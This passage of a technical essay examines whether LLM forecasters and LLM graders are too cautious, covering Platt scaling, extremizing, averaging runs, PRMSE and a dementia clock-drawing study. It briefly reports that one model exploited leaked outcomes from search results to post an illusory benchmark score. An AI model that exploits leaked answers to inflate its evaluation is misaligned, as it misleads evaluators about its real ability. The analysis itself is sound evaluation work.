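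In the other case, o3 gave a 97% chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It had first estimated 98%, then subtracted one percentage point for unknown risks. This was hedging by o3's own account, but the month included the Paris Olympics, when records are especially likely to fall. Even if 98% was exactly right, the reduction worsened the expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

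Both events happened, so these examples have the same problem as grouping by outcome. To show that o3 hedges, an auditor would have to collect all its forecasts near 60% and count how many came true.

### Platt scaling and extremizing

The simplest form of Platt scaling, the logistic correction described earlier, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a coefficient a (the calibration slope). A forecast of p becomes pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). The correction pushes forecasts away from 0.5 if a is above 1 and toward 0.5 if a is below 1. A forecast of 0.5 doesn't change. The full version also adds a constant, which can correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

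*Extremizing* means pushing a forecast toward 0 or 1, usually after combining answers from several people or models. One common method averages the log-odds of the answers and multiplies the result by a coefficient. Alur and colleagues show that this is the same as Platt scaling, except that it starts from the geometric mean of the answers (rescaled so that the chances of Yes and No add up to 1) instead of the ordinary average. The choice of average matters most when one answer is near 0 or 1. For answers of 0.6 and 0.99, the ordinary average is 0.80, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.92.

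Alur and colleagues use a coefficient of √3, about 1.73. Here is what it would do in the running example, with an extra forecaster who hedges only slightly:

| Forecaster | Original forecasts | Scaled by √3 | Brier score before | Brier score after | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.160 | 0.174 | 1 |
| Slight hedger | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 1.2 |
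| Hedger | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.200 | 0.177 | 3.4 |

Scaling by √3 improves the hedger's score and worsens the optimal forecaster's. It also worsens the slight hedger's score, because the correction is much too strong. So a model whose score gets worse under this scaling may still be hedging a little.

### The AIA Forecaster's results

For each question, ten agents based on o3 search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements, runs more searches to resolve them, and replaces the average probability only if it is highly confident in the change. Platt scaling comes last. Alur and colleagues took its value of √3 from earlier theoretical work to avoid tailoring it to their test questions.

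They tested the corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes yes/no questions from prediction markets and from data series such as stock prices.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Platt scaling with √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to the other questions in the set | 0.1071 |

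All three versions of Platt scaling improved on the average of ten runs, which suggests that this average was too cautious. The size of the gain is less certain. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for scaling and for the complete system, which includes the supervisor. The supervisor without scaling scored 0.1125, so the supervisor may account for up to a quarter of the improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They report no significance test for the scaling, but a rough calculation puts the standard error of the gain at about 0.003 if the questions are independent.

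The best coefficient for the AI, chosen with knowledge of the outcomes, was 2.27. Alur and colleagues also scaled the forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and found a best coefficient of 1.72. The human forecasts therefore needed extremizing too, and reinforcement learning from human feedback can't explain why. The AI's larger coefficient may reflect some additional caution, but Alur and colleagues do not report how precise either estimate is.

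Each AI forecast combined the answers from ten runs, and the superforecasters' forecast for each question was the median of about eight people's answers. Combining answers can produce this kind of caution even if none of the individual answers is hedged.

### Why an average can be too cautious

Suppose half of all events of some kind happen, and two people each have a clue about them. Each clue is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. When both clues point to Yes, both people correctly give a probability of 0.8, so the average is also 0.8.

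Of 100 events, 50 happen, and both clues point to Yes for 32 of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 50). Both clues also wrongly point to Yes for 2 of the 50 that do not happen (0.2 × 0.2 × 50). So when both people say 0.8, the event happens 32 times out of 34, or 94% of the time. Their average is still 0.8, which is too low even though neither person is too cautious, because averaging does not count the agreement between two separate clues as extra evidence.

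Doubling the log-odds of 0.8 gives 0.94, so the right coefficient here is 2. If both people had seen the same clue, it would be 1. For a larger group of calibrated forecasters, the right coefficient can range from 1, if they all know the same things, to the number of forecasters, if each has an independent clue. In the two-person example, one person's forecasts alone have a Brier score of 0.16. Averaging the two people's forecasts improves this to 0.131, and extremizing the average improves it to 0.118.

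*Combining Probability Forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that an average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) added that random errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. Someone who believes an event has a 97% chance can overstate it by at most 3 points but can understate it by far more, so averaging many such answers gives less than 97%. Taking the median avoids this problem, but not the one caused by forecasters having separate clues.

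The coefficient √3 comes from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), which analyzes forecasts from a large group of experts whose information partly overlaps. Its method moves the experts' average away from their shared prior, which need not be 0.5. The theory gives no particular reason to multiply the log-odds of one model's answers by √3.

Repeated runs of a model on the same evidence contain no separate information, so averaging them mainly removes noise. As the discussion of slopes showed, this kind of averaging can also leave the result too cautious. The AIA agents are an intermediate case because each chooses its own searches and may find different articles.

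Averaging ten AIA runs lowered the Brier score by 0.0042. Because averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the noise variance, that variance was about 0.0047, so answers to the same question typically varied by about 7 percentage points. Alur and colleagues do not report the best coefficient for single runs, so we cannot tell how much of the caution came from o3 and how much from averaging.

### Evidence against hedging

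In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried the same correction on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. Their 1,587 test questions came from ForecastBench releases between May and July 2026. Scaling by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The increase is not much larger than its likely standard error of about 0.002, but the result does not support a strong correction.

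Shrinking the forecasts improved the score slightly. Pulling each probability toward the average for a group of related questions lowered it to 0.1503, and pulling all of them toward zero lowered it to 0.1498. Averaging ten runs lowered it much further, to 0.1417.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that LLMs were overconfident on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Platt scaling with fitted coefficients improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. Their version applies the coefficient to the probability itself instead of its log-odds. But the corrections did not carry over to another site, Kalshi, where the one learned for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B worsened its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251 and raised its expected calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148 on 3,208 questions.

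*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions and also found overconfidence more common than underconfidence. The models were most overconfident when they gave high probabilities. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened about half the time.

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLMs to forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 FIFA World Cup. They averaged the models' probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and found no consistent bias in either direction. However, 104 matches may be too few to detect moderate hedging.

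Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a search agent on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025. Platt scaling produced small gains when the agent ran on Kimi K2.5, but no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Murphy also fitted the amount of shrinkage toward 0.5 for Gemini's averaged forecasts, and the best amount was none. Those forecasts thus appear to have been neither much too hedged nor much too extreme. Murphy's software did add some hedging by raising any probability below 2% to 2% and lowering any above 98% to 98%.

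### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Forecasts examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | o3 | Ten runs, averaged | Too cautious |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Single runs | √3 scaling made them worse |
| Dai and colleagues | Seven LLMs | Single runs | Overconfident |
| *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting* | Twelve LLMs | Five runs, averaged | Mostly overconfident |
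| Schröder and colleagues | Seven LLMs | Average across models | No consistent bias |
| Murphy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five runs, averaged | No clear gain from scaling |

Averaging is a likely reason why the AIA results and those for GPT-5.1 disagree. Yuan and colleagues describe the scaled forecasts as averages in one passage, but their scores show that they scaled single runs. Those runs were also noisier. Averaging ten of them lowered the Brier score by 0.0100, which implies that answers to the same question typically varied by 10 or 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the AIA Forecaster.

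Scaling amplifies noise, especially near the middle of the range. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and each run of a model is equally likely to give 0.6 or 0.4. A single run's expected Brier score is 0.26. Scaling by √3 changes the answers to 0.67 and 0.33, which raises the expected score to 0.278. If the developer averages many runs first, the result is 0.5, which scaling doesn't change, and the score is 0.25. Many ForecastBench questions ask whether a price or another number will go up, and the best forecast for these is often close to 0.5.

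**The mix of questions.** LLMs seem to expect too many events to happen. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and their forecasts were on average 7 to 14 percentage points too high. When forecasts are too high at every probability level, events given an 80% chance happen less than 80% of the time, which looks like overconfidence, and events given a 20% chance happen less than 20% of the time, which looks like hedging.

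Extremizing cannot fix this, because it pushes forecasts away from 0.5 whether or not they are on the right side of it. If an event's true probability is 0.40 and the forecast is 0.55, extremizing would move the forecast to 0.59. Adding a constant to the log-odds would help, but the right constant depends on the questions.

Platt scaling may have failed on Kalshi because it was fitted to questions that mostly resolved No, which would make it fail on a set with more Yes outcomes. After the correction, the four models in Dai and colleagues' main comparison all called 82% to 83% of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions correctly, even though some had much better information than others. This could happen if about that share of the events did not occur and the corrected forecasts rarely exceeded 50%.

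Differences between models cannot explain all of the conflicting results. Alur and colleagues found o3's averaged forecasts too cautious, but *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found o3 fairly close to calibrated when asked directly. Models do differ, though, since scaling helped Murphy's agent more clearly when it used Kimi K2.5 than when it used Gemini.

Asking for the forecast as a story made two Claude models start hedging. Removing caution by prompting may be harder, because Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging. GPT-5.1 was told that its score would penalize overconfidence, which should have made it more cautious, so the failure of scaling is more surprising. In the World Cup study, asking for the match score before or after the probabilities made no measurable difference to accuracy.

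A model that runs its own searches may find better evidence than one given a fixed set of articles, and it will seem to hedge if its confidence doesn't rise to match. A model without search can be overconfident. Alur and colleagues tested their system on live markets and scored it on the 64 that closed by late August 2025. Its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. A forecaster who stayed close to 50% could not have scored so badly, so the system was not cautious enough when it lacked current information. Its usual scaling by √3, if switched on, would have made the errors larger.

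To separate these causes, researchers could fit the coefficient to single runs and to averages on the same questions, with and without search. Yuan and colleagues already have ten runs for each question, so they could compare single runs with averages without collecting new forecasts.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The average of several models' forecasts needs extremizing if the models have different information, but averaging gains little if they have the same information and make the same mistakes. Spiro tried to measure this overlap by subtracting the outcome from each model's forecast and correlating the resulting errors. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.77, and he concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

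Part of this correlation comes from the method, because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, all reasonable forecasts are too low, even if the forecasters have nothing in common. For example, two people who say 0.5 every time have perfectly correlated errors.

The two people with separate clues show how large this effect can be. Their clues are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.64. For calibrated forecasters whose clues about a yes/no event are equally informative and independent apart from the outcome,

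correlation between errors = 1 − R²

where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that each forecaster explains. An R² of 0.23 would give a correlation of 0.77, the same as Spiro's. His models were not calibrated, so the formula is only a rough guide, but their Brier scores of 0.161 to 0.183 suggest that they did not explain a large share of the variance. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the models share mistakes.

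Spiro contrasts his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in a different study. A fairer comparison would use human forecasts of the same 568 events. He could also correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. This would remove the effect of the shared outcome, and in the two-clue example the correlation would be zero. A high correlation within each group would mean that the models rely on the same information or share the same misconceptions.

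Schröder and colleagues provide better evidence that models forecast alike, because they compared the forecasts themselves. The seven models' probabilities for World Cup matches had an average correlation of 0.943. Any informed forecaster will favor the stronger team, so some agreement is expected. But averaging the seven models improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, where giving all three results equal chances would score 0.667. The models evidently had little separate information to combine, so averaging their forecasts should make them only slightly too cautious.

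### Leaked answers and copied prices

Researchers often test models on past events and try to hide anything published after the forecast date, which is difficult when the model has a search tool. When Alur and colleagues searched for information about a company's stock up to July 2024, the tool returned the stock's July 2025 price from a live display on a web page. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaks like this. Removing every forecast that an LLM judge had flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leaks probably had little effect on their main results.

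Another model, OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120b, was better at exploiting leaks. It scored 0.1076 on the team's set of prediction-market questions, slightly better than the market price at 0.1106. But 17% of its searches leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions, so Alur and colleagues dismissed the score as illusory.

Leaked answers can make a model seem to hedge too much. Suppose that when a model doesn't know the outcomes, events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Suppose also that it has already seen the answers for a tenth of the events it puts at 80%, and that all of those answers were Yes, but it still says 80% out of caution. Then 82% of the events in the group will happen. An auditor would conclude that the model should be more confident, even though its forecasts are well calibrated for events whose outcomes it doesn't know.

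Removing questions whose answers may have leaked can instead make models look more overconfident than they are. Spiro flagged 27.1% of his questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and correct. Some of these questions were probably just easy, and dropping them removes confident correct forecasts while keeping confident wrong ones. Without the flagged questions, Claude's Brier score worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. An auditor can avoid both leaks and this distortion by collecting forecasts before the events, as Schröder and colleagues did.

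A model can also look well calibrated by copying the crowd. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, including the market price in the prompt improved the AIA Forecaster's score from 0.085 to 0.075. An LLM without search improved from 0.116 to 0.103, but repeating the market price would have scored 0.096. Models with web access can also find prices themselves. In the World Cup study, the models' explanations mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often when the models could search the web.

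Murphy compared four forecasting agents with a simple baseline that used market prices where they existed and historical frequencies elsewhere. Only his own agent beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin overall, and it had no significant advantage on market questions. When a model has seen the market price, its good calibration may be due more to the traders than to the model.

A model's own judgment is easier to see when the model isn't shown the price. Murphy tested Kimi K2.5 with and without the crowd's forecast and measured how much Platt scaling changed its *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Scaling raised the index by 0.72 points when the model could see the forecast and by 1.48 points when it could not.

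## When AI judges avoid the ends of the scale

An AI judge that marks essays from 1 to 5 may rarely give a 1 or a 5. Auditors check such a judge against ratings from human experts, but two experts can give the same essay a 3 and a 5, whereas a forecast of a football match can be checked against a single result. Some of the spread in human grades therefore comes from disagreement among raters, which a good judge need not reproduce.

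### What should a grade predict?

Suppose a very large number of raters marked the same essay. The average of their ratings is the essay's *true score*. A single rating is the true score plus that rater's error, and if the errors are random, the variances add up:

variance of ratings = variance of true scores + variance of rater errors

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true scores. It equals the correlation between the scores of two raters who mark the same essays independently, so an auditor can estimate it.

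If the reliability is 0.6, a judge that gave every essay its exact true score would have √0.6, or 77%, of the standard deviation of single ratings. An auditor who expected the two spreads to match would call this perfect judge too cautious. The same grades look better against the average of several raters:

| Reference rating | Standard deviation (single rating = 1) | Perfect judge's dispersion ratio |
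|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 0.77 |
| Average of two raters | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Average of five raters | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| True score | 0.77 | 1 |

The efficiency slope is 1 in every row, because random rater errors only add noise to the outcome.

A perfect judge also agrees with a rater more closely than another rater would. Its correlation with a single rating is 0.77, while two raters correlate at 0.6. Agreement between humans is therefore not an upper limit for an AI. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, report a case in which an AI exceeded it. On 200 technical questions, the best judge's agreement with people was 0.620, compared with 0.562 between people. (They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.)

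Even the average of many raters can be the wrong target, because raters can share a mistake. If a rubric says to ignore handwriting but most raters reward neatness, their average will reward it too, and a judge that followed the rubric would seem to make errors. Some rubrics have answers that anyone can check, such as how many of five required facts an essay mentions. Those correct answers contain no rater error, so a perfect judge's grades would be just as spread out. An auditor needs to choose among these targets before deciding that a judge's grades are too close together.

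### Kelley's formula

In the 1920s the statistician Truman Kelley gave a formula for estimating a true score from an observed one:

estimated true score = reliability × rating + (1 − reliability) × average rating

Suppose ratings average 3 and have a reliability of 0.6. If a rater gives an essay a 5, the estimate of its true score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. Essays that receive a 5 include some that a generous rater scored too high, so their true scores average less than 5. If two raters both give a 5, the reliability of their average is 0.75 and the estimate rises to 4.5.

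Kelley's estimate is the conditional mean if true scores rise, on average, in a straight line with ratings. The standard deviation of the estimates is 60% of that of the ratings, compared with 77% for the true scores. The estimates vary less than the true scores because one rating doesn't fully determine the true score.

The formula also means that a human rater's unadjusted grades are over-dispersed as predictions of the true score, with an efficiency slope of 0.6.

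### A score that allows for rater error

Educational testing researchers have a measure of accuracy that takes rater error into account, the *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE). With M for the machine's grade and T for the true score,

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of M as a prediction of T) / Var(T)

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than giving everyone the average. Nobody can observe the true scores, T, but two human ratings of each essay are enough to estimate the variance of the rater errors. Subtracting that variance from the machine's squared error against single human ratings gives its squared error against the true scores. Subtracting it from the variance of the human ratings gives Var(T).

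Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, split the measure into parts. With r for the correlation between M and T,

PRMSE = r² − (difference in means)² / Var(T) − (SD(M) − r × SD(T))² / Var(T)

These are Mincer and Zarnowitz's three parts, with the true score as the outcome. The last part is zero when the standard deviation of the machine's grades is r times that of the true scores, so it penalizes grades that are too close together or too far apart.

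For a judge with the right mean and spread, PRMSE is the variance of its grades divided by the variance of the true scores. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) describes a test where these variances are 0.24 and 0.46, so the best estimates explain 52% of the variance in true scores.

Human ratings can have a surprisingly low PRMSE. If a rater's reliability is 0.6, the error variance is 0.4 and the true-score variance is 0.6, which gives a PRMSE of 0.33. At a reliability of 0.5, it would be zero. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) suggests that AI graders in schools should have a PRMSE comparable to that of a second human rater. A judge whose correlation with the true scores is only 0.6 can reach 0.36 by keeping its grades suitably close to the mean. It would then beat the rater with a reliability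 of 0.6, whose correlation is 0.77 but whose grades are too spread out. Applying Kelley's formula to the rater's grades raises their PRMSE to 0.60 and makes the comparison fair.

PRMSE's main advantage is that careless raters don't make a machine look worse. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores and groups of raters whose correlations with one another ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. They then evaluated the same machine scores against different pairs of raters. The ordinary R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. The spread of the ratings also depends on the raters. The true scores had a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 1.14 for the least reliable ratings and 0.83 for the most reliable. A perfect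 judge would therefore have had a dispersion ratio of 0.65 against the least reliable group and 0.89 against the most reliable.

Estimating PRMSE requires two human scores for at least some responses, according to RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a program that evaluates automated scoring. Loukina and colleagues recommend about 1,000 double-scored responses, or perhaps 500 if raters correlate above 0.65. With only 100 and unreliable raters, some of their estimates came out around 1.6, which is impossible for a true PRMSE. The method assumes that rater errors are random, so it cannot detect a mistake that all the raters share.

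### How testing organizations handle narrow machine scores

Organizations that use automated scoring often rescale the machine's scores so that their mean and standard deviation match those of human ratings. This maximizes *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), a common measure of agreement that penalizes each disagreement by its squared size. A common minimum for QWK is 0.70, but there is no accepted minimum for PRMSE.

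Casabianca and colleagues, at the Educational Testing Service, examined a question from an English test in which students described a picture for 0 to 2 points. The machine's scores had a standard deviation of 0.57, while the first human rater's had 0.63. The raters' correlation of 0.823 implies a standard deviation of 0.57 for the true scores, so the machine's narrower spread was almost exactly right. Stretching it improved QWK and worsened PRMSE:

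| Machine scores | QWK | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| Stretched to the raters' standard deviation | 0.900 | 0.979 |
| Set to the true scores' mean and standard deviation | 0.894 | 0.986 |

The differences are tiny because this machine predicted true scores almost perfectly. A less accurate machine's scores would have to be stretched more to match the spread of the raters' scores, and the question would then count for more in the total than its information justifies.

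In one experiment by Casabianca and colleagues, losing information did more harm than having the wrong spread. Stretching the machine scores to about one and a half times the best standard deviation cut PRMSE to 0.68, but 99.3% of students still got the same overall performance level as with human scoring, the same share as with the original machine scores. When the researchers added noise instead, PRMSE fell to 0.60 and the share fell to 97.5%. On a shortened test, where the question counted for more, the shares were 98.7% with stretching and 95.8% with noise. However, scores were rounded to whole points, which would have hidden some of the stretching.

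### The clock-drawing study

In a common screening test for dementia, patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs score drawings and concluded that the LLMs avoid both ends of the scale. They compared the LLMs with image-recognition models, including vision transformers they had fine-tuned on scored drawings.

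The comparison used 597 drawings from a survey of older Americans, with 100 at each human score from 1 to 5 and 97 at 0. The best LLM, GPT-5, had an average absolute error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.52 for the best vision model. Both were within one point of the human score on more than 90% of drawings.

As evidence of compression, Zhang and colleagues regressed the models' grades on the human scores, which gives the reverse slope. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the vision model's (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). But an efficient judge's reverse slope equals R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the human scores, so a less accurate judge has a lower slope. The variance in this set is 2.90, and the root mean squared errors were 0.95 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for the vision model. Efficient judges with those errors would have slopes of 0.69 and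 0.74, a difference of 0.050. GPT-5's larger errors are therefore enough to explain its lower slope.

Zhang and colleagues also counted errors toward the center of the scale, which GPT-5 made on 34.0% of the drawings and the vision model on 25.6%. But GPT-5 made more errors of every kind. Judging from the reported error figures, its grade differed from the human grade on about 57% of drawings, compared with about 42% for the vision model. About 60% of each model's errors were toward the center.

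Any error on a drawing with a human score of 0 or 5 has to be toward the center, because the scale ends there. These drawings account for 141 of GPT-5's roughly 203 errors toward the center. GPT-5 made about 200 errors on the drawings that humans scored from 1 to 4, and only about 60 of them were toward the center.

#### The top of the scale

Of the 100 drawings that humans had scored 5, GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 and a 4 to 60. It also gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings that humans had scored 4, so reluctance to use the top grade may not fully explain why it marked down the first group.

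Sorting by GPT-5's grade changes the picture. These 48 drawings had an average human score of 4.46, and any others that received a 5 had human scores of 3 or less, so GPT-5's top grades were too high by at least half a point on average. (The top grade can never be too low on average, but half a point is a large excess.)

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26% of the 4s and 22% of the 5s, so it could not tell them apart. This explanation fits the counts better than that of Zhang and colleagues, who took the 26 drawings as a sign that GPT-5 could give a 5 but held back when it should have given one. If it had given more 5s in the same way, it would have spoiled about as many correct grades on the 4s as it fixed wrong grades on the 5s.

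We can't tell from these counts whether GPT-5's 4s were too low. Among the drawings it graded 4, the 60 that humans scored 5 raise the average human score, while any that humans scored 3 or less lower it. An auditor could find out by using the full confusion matrix, which counts every combination of human score and GPT-5 grade, to average the human scores at each GPT-5 grade. The auditor would also need to weight the drawings to restore the natural mix of scores, since this sample was balanced by design.

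#### The bottom of the scale

The evidence for compression is stronger at the low end. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, but a 0 to only 2 of the 100 that they had scored 1. It gave a 0 to 35% of the first group, so it could tell the two groups apart to some extent. Its standard for giving a 0 was too strict for this sample, and giving 0s more readily would probably have reduced its errors.

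The AI judge might not have been too strict for the survey as a whole. The test set of roughly 12,700 drawings had only 97 with a score of 0, which is less than 1%, compared with 16% in the balanced sample. If 1s were 20 times as common as 0s, the 2 errors in the sample would correspond to 40 in practice, much closer to 57.

These errors also matter less for screening than the study suggests. It counted a patient as impaired if the score was 3 or lower, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 does not change the result. They would matter to a doctor tracking how far a patient had declined.

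#### Changing the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tried two other prompts with GPT-5. One added 30 scored drawings, five for each score. The other removed the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious.

| Prompt | Average absolute error | Correct on human 0s | Correct on human 5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

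They concluded that the tendency is intrinsic to current models because neither prompt removed it. But GPT-5's accuracy on the 5s ranged from 5% to 52% depending on the prompt, so the prompt caused much of the problem at the top of the scale. With the examples, GPT-5's root mean squared error was 0.84, slightly better than the vision model's 0.87.

The pattern at the low end is harder to dismiss because it barely changed with the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues found similar errors in the other LLMs and in a separate set of Thai drawings. They suggest that training on human preferences may have led the models to avoid extreme ratings, as people do, but they did not test this.

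### Why grades bunch together

Requiring an AI judge to give whole-number grades can hide differences between essays. If its best estimates are 3.6 for half of the essays and 4.4 for the rest, every essay gets a 4. Rounding can also exaggerate differences, since estimates of 3.4 and 4.6 become 3 and 5. It is most likely to compress grades when the essays are of similar quality.

**Reporting the most likely grade.** An LLM assigns a probability to each possible grade before it writes one. At a temperature of zero, the setting used for the clock drawings, it writes the most likely one. This can hide large differences and magnify small ones:

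| Essay | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Most likely grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 4 | 3.6 |
| B | 0% | 60% | 40% | 4 | 4.4 |
| C | 0% | 40% | 60% | 5 | 4.6 |

An AI judge that always reports the single most likely grade can give two essays the same grade even when one is much better. If the judge is unsure about most essays and a middle grade is the most likely for each, nearly all of them will receive it. For yes/no events, reporting the most likely outcome has the opposite effect, because it turns every forecast into a 0 or a 1.

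Developers can fix this by averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities aren't available, they can run the model repeatedly at a higher temperature and average the grades. Neither method removes errors that the model makes every time. When Yang and colleagues had judges vote repeatedly on which of two answers was better, errors in different runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. Taking a majority of five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

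A vague rubric can lead an AI judge to avoid the top score. In the clock prompt, a 4 was "reasonably accurate" and a 5 was an "accurate depiction of the clock task". Without more information about where human raters draw this line, a judge should give many good clocks a score between 4 and 5. This shrinkage is rational given the prompt, but the developer can reduce it with a clearer rubric or, as in the clock study, scored examples.

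Some systems show the judge an answer's earlier score when it grades a revision. If the old score was 3 and the judge gave it a weight of 0.3, a revision worth a 5 would get 4.4 and one worth a 1 would get 1.6. If the old scores varied at random, they would add noise instead of pulling grades toward the middle.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight LLMs on 20 fixed texts, graded from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4. This lowered the average grade for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that Claude graded 4 or higher fell by 22 percentage points.

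On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to zero and its probability of giving a 4 rose to 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The effect was therefore not always a simple pull toward the earlier score. All the earlier scores were below 4, so the experiment did not test whether a high one would raise the grades of poor work. The downward shift it demonstrated can empty the top of the scale without compressing the bottom.

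It can be rational for a judge to use an earlier score, because a real earlier grade for the same text is a second rating, and combining ratings makes an estimate more reliable. The models had no information showing that these scores were random. But developers who want an independent grade should leave the earlier one out, because telling the judge to ignore it may not work. On a summarization task, GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. The warning was more effective when GPT-4.1 classified business messages, where a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy by 8 percentage points without the warning and made no difference with it.

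### Learning a correction from human ratings

The simplest correction for individual grades is the line from a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, fitted to a representative sample of answers that people have rated. One rating per answer is enough, because random rater errors don't bias the slope. Rating 1,000 answers once gives a better estimate of the line than rating 500 answers twice. Second ratings are necessary only for calculating PRMSE.

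Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a linear correction with a small neural network that can learn a curve. The data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers with detailed grades from 1 to 5. The grades came from GPT-4, which stood in for human raters, and the biased judge was a simulation. Morandi created its grades from GPT-4's by applying a formula that made them lower, bent the scale, rewarded some long answers and added noise. The results for 200 test answers therefore show how well each method undoes a known distortion:

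| Correction | Rated examples | Error in the average grade | Average absolute error per answer | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.896 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.896 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.896 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.917 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.922 |

Using more than 100 examples did not improve the linear correction, because a straight line cannot fit a curve. Morandi repeated the linear test 50 times with the same result, but ran the neural network only once for each sample size.

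The simulated judge's grades were too far apart, although Morandi describes them as compressed. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.86 and 0.84, and a slope below 1 indicates too much spread. The judge's formula multiplied each reference grade by 0.85, which reduced the spread, but the term that bent the scale added back more than was lost. Dividing the correlation by the slope gives a dispersion ratio of about 1.05. The linear correction therefore raised the grades and moved them closer together.

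Morandi proposes treating a slope below 0.3 as a warning that the judge has almost no relationship with human ratings, which reflects the same confusion. A judge with a 0.9 correlation with human ratings would also have a slope of 0.3 if its grades varied three times as much as the human ones, and a linear correction would work very well for it.

Morandi also measured how closely the distribution of corrected grades matched that of the reference grades. This measure is useful for reporting how many answers earned each grade, but matching the distributions is a poor goal for individual grades. An exact match would give the corrected grades the same standard deviation as the reference grades, and any imperfect judge's grades should vary less than that.

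#### A correct average can hide wrong grades

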